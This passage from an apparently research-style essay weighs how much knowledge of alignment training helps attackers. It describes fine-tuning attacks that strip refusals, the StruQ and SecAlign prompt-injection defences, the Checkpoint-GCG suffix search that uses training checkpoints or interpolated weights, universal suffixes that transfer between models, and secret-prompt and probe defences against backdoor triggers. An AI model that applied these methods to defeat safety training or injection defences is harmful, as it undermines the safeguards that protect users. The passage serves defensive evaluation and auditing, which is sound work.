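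The effect of having the safety data is less clear. TAR's developers used one set of documents for the knowledge they wanted to remove and another for the biology they wanted to keep. Qi and colleagues retrained the model on each set separately, and either one largely restored its accuracy on the weapons-related questions. An attacker could evidently do well without the first set, but both sets came from the defence's own training data, so the result doesn't show how well an outsider's data would work. With RepNoise, 100 unrelated harmless examples were enough to undo the defence.

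Neither these experiments nor those by Hsiung and colleagues on similarity to the safety data compared attackers who had that data with attackers who didn't. TamperBench varied the attacks and models but not what the attacker knew about the training. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's training methods and some of its internal data, but had no outside team for comparison.

Knowing the recipe or the data may do little to raise an attacker's success rate at removing refusals, because attackers with their own examples can already remove most of them. That knowledge could still let an attacker use fewer examples, make fewer attempts, or do less damage to the model's other abilities. The experiments here don't measure those benefits.

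The protein experiments suggest that, for filtered models, the removed documents could be more useful to an attacker than the safety data. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. But the model's biology results were similar to those of o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Wallace and colleagues thought this might mean that more biology data would not quickly help an attacker much, but they did not test putting the filtered documents back.

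## Testing with the developer's own training checkpoints

An attacker who has a model's final weights may still lack the checkpoints that its developer saved during training, θ_c in the notation above. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) tested how much those checkpoints help in *Alignment Under Pressure*. Their study is the most direct test of an attacker informed about alignment training, because all the attackers it compares have the final weights and use the same search method, but only some have the checkpoints. They posted the paper in May 2025 and later expanded the experiments and retitled it. Most of the figures below come from the expanded version.

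### StruQ and SecAlign

The study tested two defences against prompt injection. Applications usually give a model its instructions and the material it should work on as a single piece of text, so the model cannot reliably tell them apart. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an older flaw in databases, which used to receive commands and data in one string, so attackers could disguise commands as data. The lasting fix was to send the two separately, which StruQ tries to do for language models.

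StruQ uses a program to put the instruction and the data into separate sections, divided by special tokens, and to delete anything in the data that imitates those tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to obey only the instruction section. Half of the training examples are ordinary. In the other half, any example that includes data also has a second instruction planted in the data, taken from elsewhere in the same public dataset, and the model learns to answer as if it weren't there. In tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, but the gradient-based attack GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

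Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed this weakness on StruQ's training objective, which minimises

−log π(y_c | x),

where x is a prompt with a planted instruction and y_c is the answer to the genuine one. This makes the right answer more probable but doesn't directly make y_r, the answer to the planted instruction, less probable. A model can write so many different answers that raising the probability of one may hardly affect another.

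SecAlign therefore uses preference training, with y_c as the chosen answer and y_r as the rejected one, and minimises the DPO loss given earlier. No labelling is needed, because the public dataset already contains an answer to each planted instruction. On one Llama model, the average log-probability of the rejected answers was about −140 after StruQ's training and about −300 after SecAlign's. Chen and colleagues reported that handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and that the strongest optimised attack succeeded 8% of the time on Llama 3 and 1% on Mistral. Their attacker had the final weights, so by most definitions this was already a white-box result.

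### Why a search on the final model stalls

GCG looks for a suffix s, a short string added to the attacker's text, that maximises

f(s; w) = log P(y | p, s; w),

where p is the rest of the prompt, including the planted instruction, y is the output the attacker wants, and w stands for the model's weights. Nobody can try every suffix. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ suffixes of only ten tokens. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, uses gradients to guess which replacement tokens might help, tries some of them, and keeps the best.

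This works well when small changes to the suffix make a noticeable difference. On a well-defended model, almost every suffix leaves the output the attacker wants extremely improbable, and changing a token or two rarely helps. When Chen and colleagues plotted the progress of GCG on Llama 3, the search against SecAlign levelled off further from its goal than the search against StruQ had started. They took this as a sign of SecAlign's robustness, but the curve would look much the same if good suffixes existed and the search never reached them.

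Yang and colleagues suspected that it was starting in the wrong place. The defence's training produces a sequence of weights,

w₀ → w₁ → … → w_N,

where w₀ is an ordinary chat model, before the defence's training, and w_N is the defended model. On w₀, GCG succeeds almost every time. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, first finds a suffix that works there, then uses it as the starting point for a search on a slightly later checkpoint, and continues in this way until it reaches w_N. Each checkpoint serves as a stepping stone to the next.

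They explain why this might work with an approximation. If ℓ is the defence's training loss and η the size of a training step, then

f(s; w_{i+1}) ≈ f(s; w_i) − η ∇f(s; w_i) · ∇ℓ(w_i).

The training is designed to make the attacker's output less probable, so the dot product is probably positive and each training step makes the current suffix slightly less effective. But each step is small, so if the best suffix for the new weights resembles the best one for the old weights, the search can recover the lost effectiveness with a few replacements.

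In one example that Yang and colleagues tracked, the suffix often lost much of its effect at a new checkpoint and regained it within a few search steps. Searches that started from scratch at each checkpoint succeeded early in training but soon stopped making progress. They acknowledge that the argument is only a heuristic, since a suffix consists of whole tokens and can't change smoothly with the weights.

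They also gave the suffix found at each checkpoint to the final model and measured the model's attention, or how strongly it draws on each part of its input. As the search moved from about checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 50, the final model's attention shifted from the user's request to the attacker's text, although the search had not yet used the final model. The search also spent most of its steps between these checkpoints. The analysis includes only attacks that eventually succeeded, so it can't show whether failed attacks lacked this shift.

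### Results with the same number of search steps

Yang and colleagues used the published code to apply both defences to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They attacked each model on 50 samples that came with data, taken from AlpacaFarm, a collection of test instructions. The planted instruction was to produce one harmless word, and the attack succeeded if the reply began with that word.

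They ran ordinary GCG on the defended model twice. One run used 500 steps per sample, the budget in the original evaluations. The other used, for each sample, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had needed across all its checkpoints. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the 50 samples.

| Defence | Model | Ordinary search, 500 steps | Ordinary search, equal budget | Search with checkpoints |
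|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | Llama 3 | 6 (2–16) | 12 (6–24) | 88 (76–94) |
| SecAlign | Mistral | 18 (10–31) | 22 (13–35) | 96 (87–99) |
| SecAlign | Qwen 2 | 32 (21–46) | 32 (21–46) | 84 (71–92) |
| StruQ | Llama 3 | 26 (16–40) | 50 (37–63) | 100 (93–100) |
| StruQ | Mistral | 88 (76–94) | 90 (79–96) | 100 (93–100) |
| StruQ | Qwen 2 | 48 (35–61) | 52 (39–65) | 90 (79–96) |

Against SecAlign on Llama 3, checkpoints raised the success rate from 6% with ordinary search to 88% with Checkpoint-GCG, or from 12% to 88% with equal budgets. Checkpoint-GCG's highest success rate against SecAlign, 96%, was on a different model, so comparing it with the 6% would be misleading. All three gaps for SecAlign are far too large to be due to the choice of samples. For StruQ on Mistral, ordinary search already succeeded so often that checkpoints could add very little.

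Some of SecAlign's original near-zero result seems to have come from a mistake in the test. For GCG alone, the reported success rates were 0% on Llama 3 and 1% on Mistral, but Yang and colleagues got 6% and 18% with the same number of steps. They found that the original code optimised the suffix with one prompt format and tested it with another, which probably made the attack look weaker. The gap is even larger for StruQ on Mistral, where the reported rate was 15% and the new test got 88%. Yang and colleagues also give two different figures, 26% and 42%, for ordinary search against StruQ on Llama 3, apparently for the same test.

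### What the comparison isolates

The equal-budget test separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of effort better than most of the earlier experiments. In the MELON experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the informed attacker learned the defence's design and its hidden instruction together. Many other studies gave informed attackers better methods or more attempts in addition to more knowledge. The equal-budget test kept the algorithm, the defended model, the samples and the definition of success the same, and matched the number of steps on each sample. The main difference was where the search on the final model began.

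An attacker with thousands of steps might not spend them all on one unpromising start. Yang and colleagues tested repeated restarts from random text against SecAlign on Llama 3, but with only 500 steps in total, and the attack succeeded 6% of the time. Starting from a suffix that had worked on another sample raised the rate to 16%. Three published improvements to GCG, with the same budget as Checkpoint-GCG, reached 2%, 10% and 16%. All of these rates are far below 88%, though restarts with the full budget would have been a more demanding comparison.

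The effect also doesn't depend on GCG. The same idea combined with BEAST, a search method that uses no gradients, succeeded on 80% of 20 samples. Without checkpoints, BEAST never succeeded.

The number of checkpoints mattered a great deal, as the next table shows for SecAlign on Llama 3, again with 20 samples. "Largest updates" means the checkpoints where training changed the model most.

| How the checkpoints were chosen | Number | Success (%) | Average search steps |
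|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 898 | 100 | 4,228 |
| Largest updates | 102 | 100 | 3,077 |
| Largest updates | 64 | 100 | 2,033 |
| Largest updates | 29 | 90 | 1,475 |
| Largest updates | 12 | 45 | 1,213 |
| Largest updates | 5 | 20 | 798 |
| Every tenth | 91 | 95 | 4,037 |
| Every hundredth | 10 | 65 | 2,659 |

With 20 samples, a difference of 5 or 10 points means little, but the fall from 100% to 20% is clear. If the checkpoints are too far apart, a suffix for one is a poor starting point for the next. Choosing the checkpoints with the largest updates requires information from the training run, which a developer would have in its logs. An attacker without that information could use every tenth checkpoint and do about as well, but would need more steps.

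### Without the checkpoints

In the comparison so far, Checkpoint-GCG had two advantages over ordinary GCG. It used the saved checkpoints and also w₀, the model from before the defence's training. Ordinary GCG did not use w₀, even though w₀ was a public chat model in all three cases and any attacker could have downloaded it.

Yang and colleagues separated the two by giving the attacker only the undefended and the defended weights. The attacker then made stand-ins for the missing checkpoints by interpolation, which mixes the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

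w(α) = (1 − α) w₀ + α w_N.

At α = 0 this is the undefended model, and at α = 1 it is the defended one. Values in between give models that the developer never trained but that should be partly defended. The attacker moves from one model to the next as before. The attack succeeded on 90% of 20 samples (95% confidence interval 70% to 97%), similar to the results with real checkpoints.

So most of the gain doesn't seem to require secret information. Someone who downloads a defended model and knows which public model its developer started from has everything needed for interpolation. Keeping the checkpoints private would not protect such a model much. The 76-point gap on Llama 3 also isn't a good estimate of what an outsider gains from stolen checkpoints, because an outsider with the same final weights could close much of that gap with a better method.

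Interpolation may work particularly well here because the defences make a fairly small change to a finished chat model. SecAlign uses LoRA to add weights numbering less than 0.5% of the original ones, and interpolation gradually scales up their effect. But a developer's full alignment training has several stages and starts from a base model that can't yet hold a conversation. Weights halfway between that base model and the finished one might not produce a usable model, and these experiments don't test whether they do.

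### Without the user's request or the target's weights

In the tests above, the attacker also knew the user's exact request and the data that came with it. Someone who plants text on a web page usually knows neither. Yang and colleagues therefore searched for universal suffixes, each meant to work on many prompts. They optimised one suffix on ten samples for each model and defence, then tried it unchanged on the other 198 suitable AlpacaFarm samples.

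Against SecAlign, the suffixes found with checkpoints succeeded on 75.3% of the new samples with Llama 3, 89.9% with Mistral and 78.3% with Qwen. Ordinary search with the same budget produced suffixes that succeeded on 0% to 3.5%. On 500 prompts from a different collection, the success rate with checkpoints fell to 40.0% for Llama 3 but hardly changed for Mistral and Qwen. Without checkpoints, StruQ was easier to defeat than SecAlign. Ordinary search with an equal budget found suffixes that succeeded on 74.2% of the new AlpacaFarm samples with Llama 3 and 91.4% with Mistral. With checkpoints, the rates were 88.9% and 99.0%.

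These percentages come from more test prompts than the earlier ones, but each measures a single suffix, and another search might find a much better or worse one. In the first version of the paper, the universal suffix for Llama 3 with SecAlign succeeded on 79 of 198 samples, or 40%, a little over half the later rate. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from changes to the method and how much from luck.

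In the last step, the attacker had no access to the weights of the target, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had attacked the larger version. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, developed the model after finding that the original SecAlign recipe damaged larger models. That recipe always put the false instruction at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When a system message with several instructions came before the user's request, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way could ignore the request and return nothing.

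The new recipe puts about half of the false instructions at the beginning of the data. Putting some at the beginning raised the share of ordinary office tasks that the 70-billion-parameter model completed on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. The recipe also replaces the public dataset's answers with the model's own before the defence training. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign starts from Llama 3.1, so both its starting weights and its training differ from those of the Llama 3 model that Yang and colleagues had defended with SecAlign.

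A universal suffix found on a related surrogate still transferred to Meta SecAlign 63.9% of the time, and the attacker only needed to send text to the target. Suffixes from other model families succeeded 0% of the time. The attacker therefore needed a surrogate from the right family as well as rough knowledge of how the defence works. A company can conceal a model's family more easily if the model is closed than if it is released. Using surrogates with the wrong base model also weakened some of the property-inference attacks by Huang and colleagues.

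Meta has published Meta SecAlign's weights, so a real attacker would not have to rely on transfer. The test used Meta SecAlign to represent a closed model that has a related open model. Most closed models don't have one, so the 0% may be the more relevant figure for them.

### Small models and one harmless word

The models in the main tests have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the results may differ for much larger ones. The confidence intervals only cover variation from the choice of samples. Yang and colleagues don't report training the defences more than once, and each run could produce a somewhat more or less robust model. They also used the Llama training settings for Qwen, so a developer who adjusted them might have defended Qwen better.

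Making a model begin its reply with one word is a reasonable test of whether it obeys a planted instruction, and the original evaluations used it too. But this is much easier than making an agent carry out a series of harmful actions, so the success rates don't measure the chance that an attacker would steal data or send an email. Nasr and colleagues got the larger Meta SecAlign to carry out attackers' tasks as an agent, using a search without checkpoints. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign with methods that exploit the models' architecture.

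The evidence on refusals is much weaker. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general instructions and 2,000 extra safety examples, then searched for suffixes that would make it answer harmful requests. Ordinary search succeeded 56% of the time and Checkpoint-GCG 68%. The answers averaged 0.34 and 0.50, respectively, on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully they helped with the request. If the test used 50 requests, like the main experiments, the 12-point difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. Ordinary search had only 500 steps, so the comparison also lacks the equal-budget control that makes the other results convincing. The first version of the paper reported success rates of 20% and 60%, but on only ten requests.

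Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned to refuse harmful requests before this experiment, so the checkpoints cover only a short additional round of safety training. The attacker knew no more about Meta's own alignment training than before. Nobody has yet used the checkpoints from a developer's complete safety training in this way, although those of fully open models such as Olmo 3 are available.

### From informed attacker to developer's audit

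The first version of the paper presented Checkpoint-GCG as the attack of an informed adversary. Yang and colleagues called such an adversary a reasonable assumption because the common alignment methods are well known, developers describe their training in technical reports, and researchers share standard datasets. These are good reasons to think that attackers know the training methods and some of the safety data, but not that they have the checkpoints, which most developers never publish.

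The later version puts more emphasis on auditing, in which the developer runs the attack on its own model before release. This fits the experiment better, since the researchers trained the defended models themselves and so had every checkpoint. A developer needs to store the checkpoints but doesn't have to do any extra training. Each search step took about three seconds on one high-end graphics processor, so an attack with 102 checkpoints and about 3,100 steps took roughly two and a half hours per sample. Almost half of the successful attacks on Llama 3 with SecAlign needed fewer than 1,000 steps.

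An audit that uses training checkpoints can show that a working suffix exists even when a search on the final model stalls. It doesn't show how likely an outsider would be to find that suffix. For SecAlign on Llama 3, an attacker who used only the final weights and ordinary GCG failed on 47 of 50 samples with 500 steps. That figure is useful for judging the risk from such an attacker, but it doesn't show that those 47 samples were safe.

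The suffixes from an audit might also help to repair the model. In a small trial, Yang and colleagues gave the defended Llama 3 model another round of preference training on 30 samples that contained the suffixes, with the proper answer to the user as the chosen reply. They then repeated the whole attack on 20 other samples, using the new checkpoints as well. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from ordinary GCG lowered it only to 85%, and training on the planted instruction alone to 95%. With 20 samples, the confidence intervals for 50% and 85% overlap slightly (30% to 70% and 64% to 95%). Training and testing also used the same planted instruction, so the model may have become harder to attack only with that instruction.

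## Should a defence be tested against an attacker who knows everything?

Yang and colleagues broke SecAlign on most samples with the help of checkpoints that few real attackers would have. Whether developers should worry about a result like that depends on an old argument in security, which recommends testing every defence against an attacker who knows everything about it. The argument has three premises:

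1. Attackers will learn how a defence works sooner or later.
2. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands attackers who know less.
3. A defence that fails only against a fully informed attacker has a real flaw, which other attackers may find.

The argument comes from cryptography, where all three are fairly solid. Language models differ from ciphers in ways that weaken each one, though not enough to make the test pointless.

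### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that the correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it at will. He objected to relying on the secrecy of tables, codebooks and machines, but the key still had to stay secret.

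His reason was practical. An army that gives the same codebook to many commanders risks losing it in every engagement, even if nobody is disloyal. He mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's marshals, and used it to help the Spanish retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to replace its codebook with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

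Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system", as Petitcolas notes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023). Shannon considered this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and also realistic in the long run, because a system's designer has to expect that others will eventually learn how it works.

One objection was that an interceptor may not know what type of cipher the sender used. Shannon replied that the choice of type can count as part of the key. Hiding a choice among n equally likely types adds log₂ n bits to the key, and each bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to consider. Three types add about 1.6 bits, whereas modern ciphers commonly use random keys of 128 bits or more. A secret design therefore helps only about as much as a very short key.

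In this argument, "everything" means everything except the key. A language model's refusals normally don't depend on a key, so an attacker who knows everything has all seven components of K and the design of any filters.

### How long a secret lasts

METU's university course *Data Protection and Security* states that "algorithms are hard to change and secrets are hard to keep". Much of the history of alignment training fits this. Developers describe their methods in papers, and Richard Weiss began to recover the document behind Claude Opus 4.5's character on the day the model came out.

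A developer might answer that a secret only has to last until the next update. If attackers need a month to work out each version of a filter and the developer releases a new one every two weeks, each version will be replaced before they finish.

Kerckhoffs knew a version of this objection. Some authorities argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if the army can change the key at will. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, such as one from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. He also thought an army in a long campaign could not count on changing its keys in time.

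These replies carry over fairly well. Dangerous instructions stay dangerous after the model that wrote them has been replaced, and a universal jailbreak works on many requests until somebody notices it. An update may also change a filter's training examples but keep its design, so understanding the old version helps attackers against the new one. Secrecy can still add useful protection for a closed model that its developer updates often. It is much less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't update the downloaded copies.

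The premise is also weaker for some components than for others. Kerckhoffs worried about codebooks because an army has to hand them out. Written rules that many employees and contractors use every day are similar. But a developer doesn't have to hand out its training checkpoints and could delete them, so outsiders may never get them.

A defence can also fail when the attacker hasn't learned its secret. RONI, a defence against poisoning, discards training examples that noticeably lower a classifier's accuracy, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't know the training set. Suciu and colleagues' poisoning attack got past RONI without that knowledge by using examples that each did little damage.

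### What a test with full knowledge covers

The second premise has a simple mathematical basis. Let A(K) be the set of attacks that someone with knowledge K could carry out, and let s(a) be the success rate of attack a. The worst that such an attacker could do is

V(K) = max s(a), over all a in A(K).

If K′ includes everything in K and the attackers have the same access, every attack in A(K) is also in A(K′), so V(K) ≤ V(K′). A defence with a low V(K′) is therefore also safe from attackers who know less.

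But a test measures only the best attack the testers found, which may fall far short of V(K′), as it did in the original tests of SecAlign. In the competition Nasr and colleagues organised, people got past some defences that an automated search could not, even though they had not been told about them.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains why this problem is worse for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can change an image's pixels gradually, and attacks with full access to an undefended classifier could generally break it. Text consists of separate tokens, which makes it much harder to search for a successful attack. Automated attacks on language models often failed on some requests even when the model had no added defence, and they did worse than skilled people.

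Schwinn and colleagues add that researchers lack a simple, useful check for language models that they have for image classifiers. A tester of an image classifier can remove all limits on the attack, so that it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the test. With a language model, even an attacker who may write any prompt can fail without considerable manual effort, so a failed attack doesn't necessarily mean the test is faulty.

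A test with full knowledge therefore supports the premise only if the testers are good enough to use what they know. In practice, that probably means giving the information to several kinds of attackers, including people, and also keeping the tests by uninformed attackers, who may find something the others missed.

### Overstated attackers

Suciu and colleagues object that tests which overestimate attackers give "an inaccurate picture of the security threat". They point out that many attacks assume full access to a classifier, although most security-critical systems use proprietary models. A developer who accepts such results without question could spend money on the wrong problem.

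Suppose, hypothetically, that ordinary attackers succeed 5% of the time against defence A and 30% against defence B, while fully informed attackers succeed 90% of the time against A and 60% against B. B does better in the worst-case test. But if a share q of all attacks comes from informed attackers, the overall success rate is 5 + 85q per cent against A and 30 + 30q per cent against B, so A is the better choice as long as q is below about 45%.

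However, developers rarely know q, and it can change quickly. If one informed attacker publishes a working attack, everybody else can use it successfully without understanding it. The average also counts all successes equally, although the best-informed attackers may have the most harmful plans. Suciu and colleagues tested many levels of attacker knowledge, and they don't conclude that developers should test only against weak attackers.

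### Flaws that nobody may find

A flaw that testers found using checkpoints may be too hard for anyone without them to find. A suffix that defeats the model exists, but an attacker might never find it among all the other possible suffixes.

Cryptography gives this objection some support. Kerckhoffs required a cipher to be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically, and conceded that no system could be mathematically undecipherable if the enemy could know how it worked. Shannon later calculated that about 30 letters of English encrypted with a simple substitution cipher usually have only one sensible reading. He distinguished the existence of a single reading from the work needed to find it, which can differ greatly between systems with equally large keys. Cryptographers don't consider a modern cipher broken just because an enemy with unlimited time could try every key.

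The comparison fails because the work needed to find a suffix is harder to estimate than the work needed to find a cipher key. For a good 128-bit cipher, no known practical method is much faster than trying keys, which takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, and experts have looked for shortcuts for decades. The evidence that a suffix is hard to find is that a few search methods, most of them recent, have failed. Against SecAlign, interpolating between two sets of weights turned out to work nearly as well as using the checkpoints.

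Someone who discovers an encryption key can read the messages encrypted with it until its owner changes it, but a developer may have to retrain a model to stop a universal suffix working. The discoverer of the suffix can also pass it on to people who have no checkpoints and no technical skill, so the risk depends on whether the most capable attacker could find it, even if a typical one couldn't.

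### A secret key and a secret design

In Petitcolas's more general reading of Kerckhoffs's requirements, any secret can cause a security failure, so a system should have as few secrets as possible and they should be easy to replace. A good key is also small, so that few people and machines have to store it, and random, so that an attacker can't guess it from general knowledge. The table applies these tests to secrets that protect language models.

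| Secret | Small? | Random? | Replaceable without retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden system prompt in ordinary language | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden probe (BEAT) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained-in secret prompt (Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety data | No | No | No |

Safety data fails every test, so it counts as part of the design. It can contain many thousands of examples, and engineers, contractors and labellers may all handle parts of it. Any attacker can guess much of its content, such as requests about weapons and malware. If it leaks, the developer can write new examples, but the model has already learned from the old ones.

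A hidden system prompt is easy to replace, but people who know what such prompts usually contain can guess much of it. The prompt is also in the model's context in every conversation, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it.

BEAT, a defence from *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to having a key. It deals with models in which a malicious supplier has planted a trigger, a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. BEAT puts a harmful request, the probe, in front of each incoming message, samples several replies, and compares their first few words with the model's replies to the probe alone. An ordinary message barely affects the refusal, but a message with the trigger usually removes it.

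Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 99.6%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen message with the trigger higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 50%. An attacker who knew the probe might find a way around it, but the company can change the probe at any time without training the model on the new one.

However, the probe isn't random, because it has to be a request that the model reliably refuses. Otherwise, there would be no refusal for the trigger to remove. If a company picked its probe from a public list of 500 harmful requests, its key would have only about 9 bits, and an attacker could prepare for the whole list.

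A replaceable secret is no use if the defence doesn't work. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT on five model configurations and found it no better than guessing on four of them. On the fifth, it caught 2% of the messages with triggers when set to allow false alarms on 5% of the messages without them. The paper suggests that the method works poorly on smaller models that lack safety training, which may not refuse the probe in the first place.

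### Tying refusals to a secret prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, use a planted trigger for protection. They consider a company that lets customers fine-tune a model but controls the training and runs the finished model itself. A customer uploads harmful examples to remove the refusals. Before training, the company adds a few safety examples, each of which starts with a secret prompt k of 150 random tokens. Training then minimises

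Σ ℓ(a | p, u) + Σ ℓ(r | k‖p, h).

The first sum covers the customer's examples, with system prompt p, user message u and answer a. The second covers the safety examples, with harmful request h and refusal r. The notation k‖p means that the secret prompt k comes directly before the system prompt. The model learns to refuse harmful requests when k is present, and the company then adds k to every conversation without showing it to the customer.

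Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples. The table shows the percentage of 275 harmful questions that the model answered without using any listed refusal phrase, a rather crude measure of success.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.9 | 75.6 |
| After the attack, safety examples without the secret prompt | 34.9 | 60.0 |
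| After the attack, safety examples with the secret prompt | 3.6 | 14.9 |

The method made better use of the 11 examples. On Llama 2, it brought the success rate almost back to its level before the attack. Without the secret prompt in the conversations, the rate rose to 26.2%, so the refusals depended on that prompt.

But these results don't show how much the secrecy contributed. Wang and colleagues also replaced the random tokens with Llama 2's default system prompt, which anyone can look up, and the success rate was still only 7.6%. The attacker in this test didn't try to exploit the public prompt. The low rate therefore came mostly from training the model to associate refusals with a particular prompt, and an attacker who knew that prompt might have done much better.

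Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They chose random tokens because users might guess a meaningful prompt and then break its link to safe behaviour. An attacker could do this by pairing the prompt with harmful answers in the uploaded examples. With the prompt present, the model would then see 100 examples of complying and 11 of refusing. The main experiments don't include such an attacker, so the 3.6% applies only to attackers who don't know the prompt.

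An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the prompt, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁶⁷⁶ different prompts of this length. The attacker would have to get the model to reveal it, or get it from someone at the company.

The timing of a leak also matters, because the attack just described requires the attacker to have the prompt before uploading the data. If the company waits until after the upload to generate a new prompt for each fine-tuning job, a customer who extracts the prompt from the finished model can't use it in the next job. The prompt would then resemble a one-time key, and the company could publish everything else about the method.

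Replacing the prompt in a finished model is harder. The model has learned to refuse when it sees those particular tokens, and with a new prompt it would probably behave much as it did without one. The company would therefore have to repeat the fine-tuning. In the experiment, one pass through the data took less than 19 seconds on a single graphics processor, but a company with thousands of customer models and much larger datasets would have a considerable bill, and would need to have kept its customers' data.

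A company can also replace the secret prompt with more safety examples. With 300 examples and no secret prompt, the attack success rate on Llama 2 was 4.7%, close to the 3.6% for 11 examples with the prompt. Suciu and colleagues distinguish defences that hide information from defences that limit what an attacker can do, which they call hardening. Hardening here required 289 more examples. Neither version would stop someone who obtained the model's weights, since they could leave out the prompt and retrain the model.

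### Should developers publish their alignment data?

A developer can build a defence on the assumption that attackers know its design and still keep the details private. Kerckhoffs's requirement is only that disclosure should do no harm.

Developers have good reasons to keep at least some alignment data confidential. They can publish a dataset later but can't withdraw it once people have copies. Preference data may also contain detailed harmful answers, which are dangerous whether or not they help anyone attack the model. O'Brien and colleagues took a similar precaution with the documents they had filtered out. Hsiung and colleagues also argue for secrecy, though their argument remains untested.

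The case for disclosure is that developers are bad at finding their own mistakes. Kerckhoffs blamed France's misplaced confidence in its ciphers partly on the lack of serious published work about breaking them. He described an encrypted dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official with the key was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try decrypting it without the key, and the officer succeeded within hours. Kerckhoffs thought that officers would avoid blunders only after they had studied codebreaking.

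Schwinn and colleagues make a similar complaint about machine learning. They argue that work on image classifiers produced many improvised defences that "relied on security through obscurity", and that research on language models risks repeating this. Most of those defences later failed, often against standard attacks that already existed when they came out. They want researchers to focus more on open models and reproducible tests, and less on record success rates against proprietary systems.

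"Obscurity" has an unusual meaning in this complaint, since many of the image defences were public. They looked strong because they disrupted the gradients that standard attacks relied on, but the underlying weakness remained, and later researchers broke most of them with fairly simple changes to the attacks. We can therefore learn little from this history about whether private training data protects a model, but it does show why outsiders need enough access to repeat a test and try a better attack.

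Public code also let Yang and colleagues find the mistake in SecAlign's original evaluation. The blind auditing game suggested that access to data can matter too.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Outsiders can catch many errors if they have the training code, the evaluation scripts and a description of the method, and an attacker would probably learn most of that eventually. The harmful answers in preference data add much less to such a check and carry the clearest risk. The harmful requests are the difficult case, because a researcher could use them to find which languages and topics the safety training missed, and so could an attacker.

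## What a robustness claim must state

Whether a developer publishes its alignment data or keeps it private, readers can only judge a robustness claim if they know what the attackers had to work with. A complete claim has this form:

*Attack success is at most x, for attackers with knowledge k, access a and budget b, over a set of goals G, with m attempts at each goal.*

An attempt is one scored try, and the attacker achieves a goal if any of the m attempts succeeds. The budget is what the attacker can spend on preparation, such as practice queries, computing time and working hours. If V again stands for the success rate of the best possible attack, the claim is

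V(k, a, b) ≤ x.

The table fills in each part with invented values for a chatbot.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The highest success rate, and who decides what counts as success | 5% of goals, judged by two experts |
| k | Which components of alignment training the attacker knows, and what they know about any filters | The written rules and the design of the filters, but no safety data |
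| a | What the attacker can do | Send prompts and read replies |
| b | Skill, time, computing power and practice queries | One expert, 40 hours, 10,000 queries |
| G | What the attacker is trying to achieve | 200 requests for help with cyberattacks |
| m | Scored tries per goal | 10 |

A claim of "near-zero attack success" gives a rough success rate but omits the conditions under which it was measured. Those conditions can change the result completely, as repeated revision of the attacks did in the *BrowseSafe++* tests of web-browsing agents.

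A robustness claim that sets no limit on the attacker's budget is probably false. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its first Frontier AI Trends Report that it had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. It is therefore more useful to ask how much work a bypass takes. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) that relies on an estimate of that work.

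The claim also has to name the exact system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A success rate reported for "the model" could refer to either product.

### What one test implies about another

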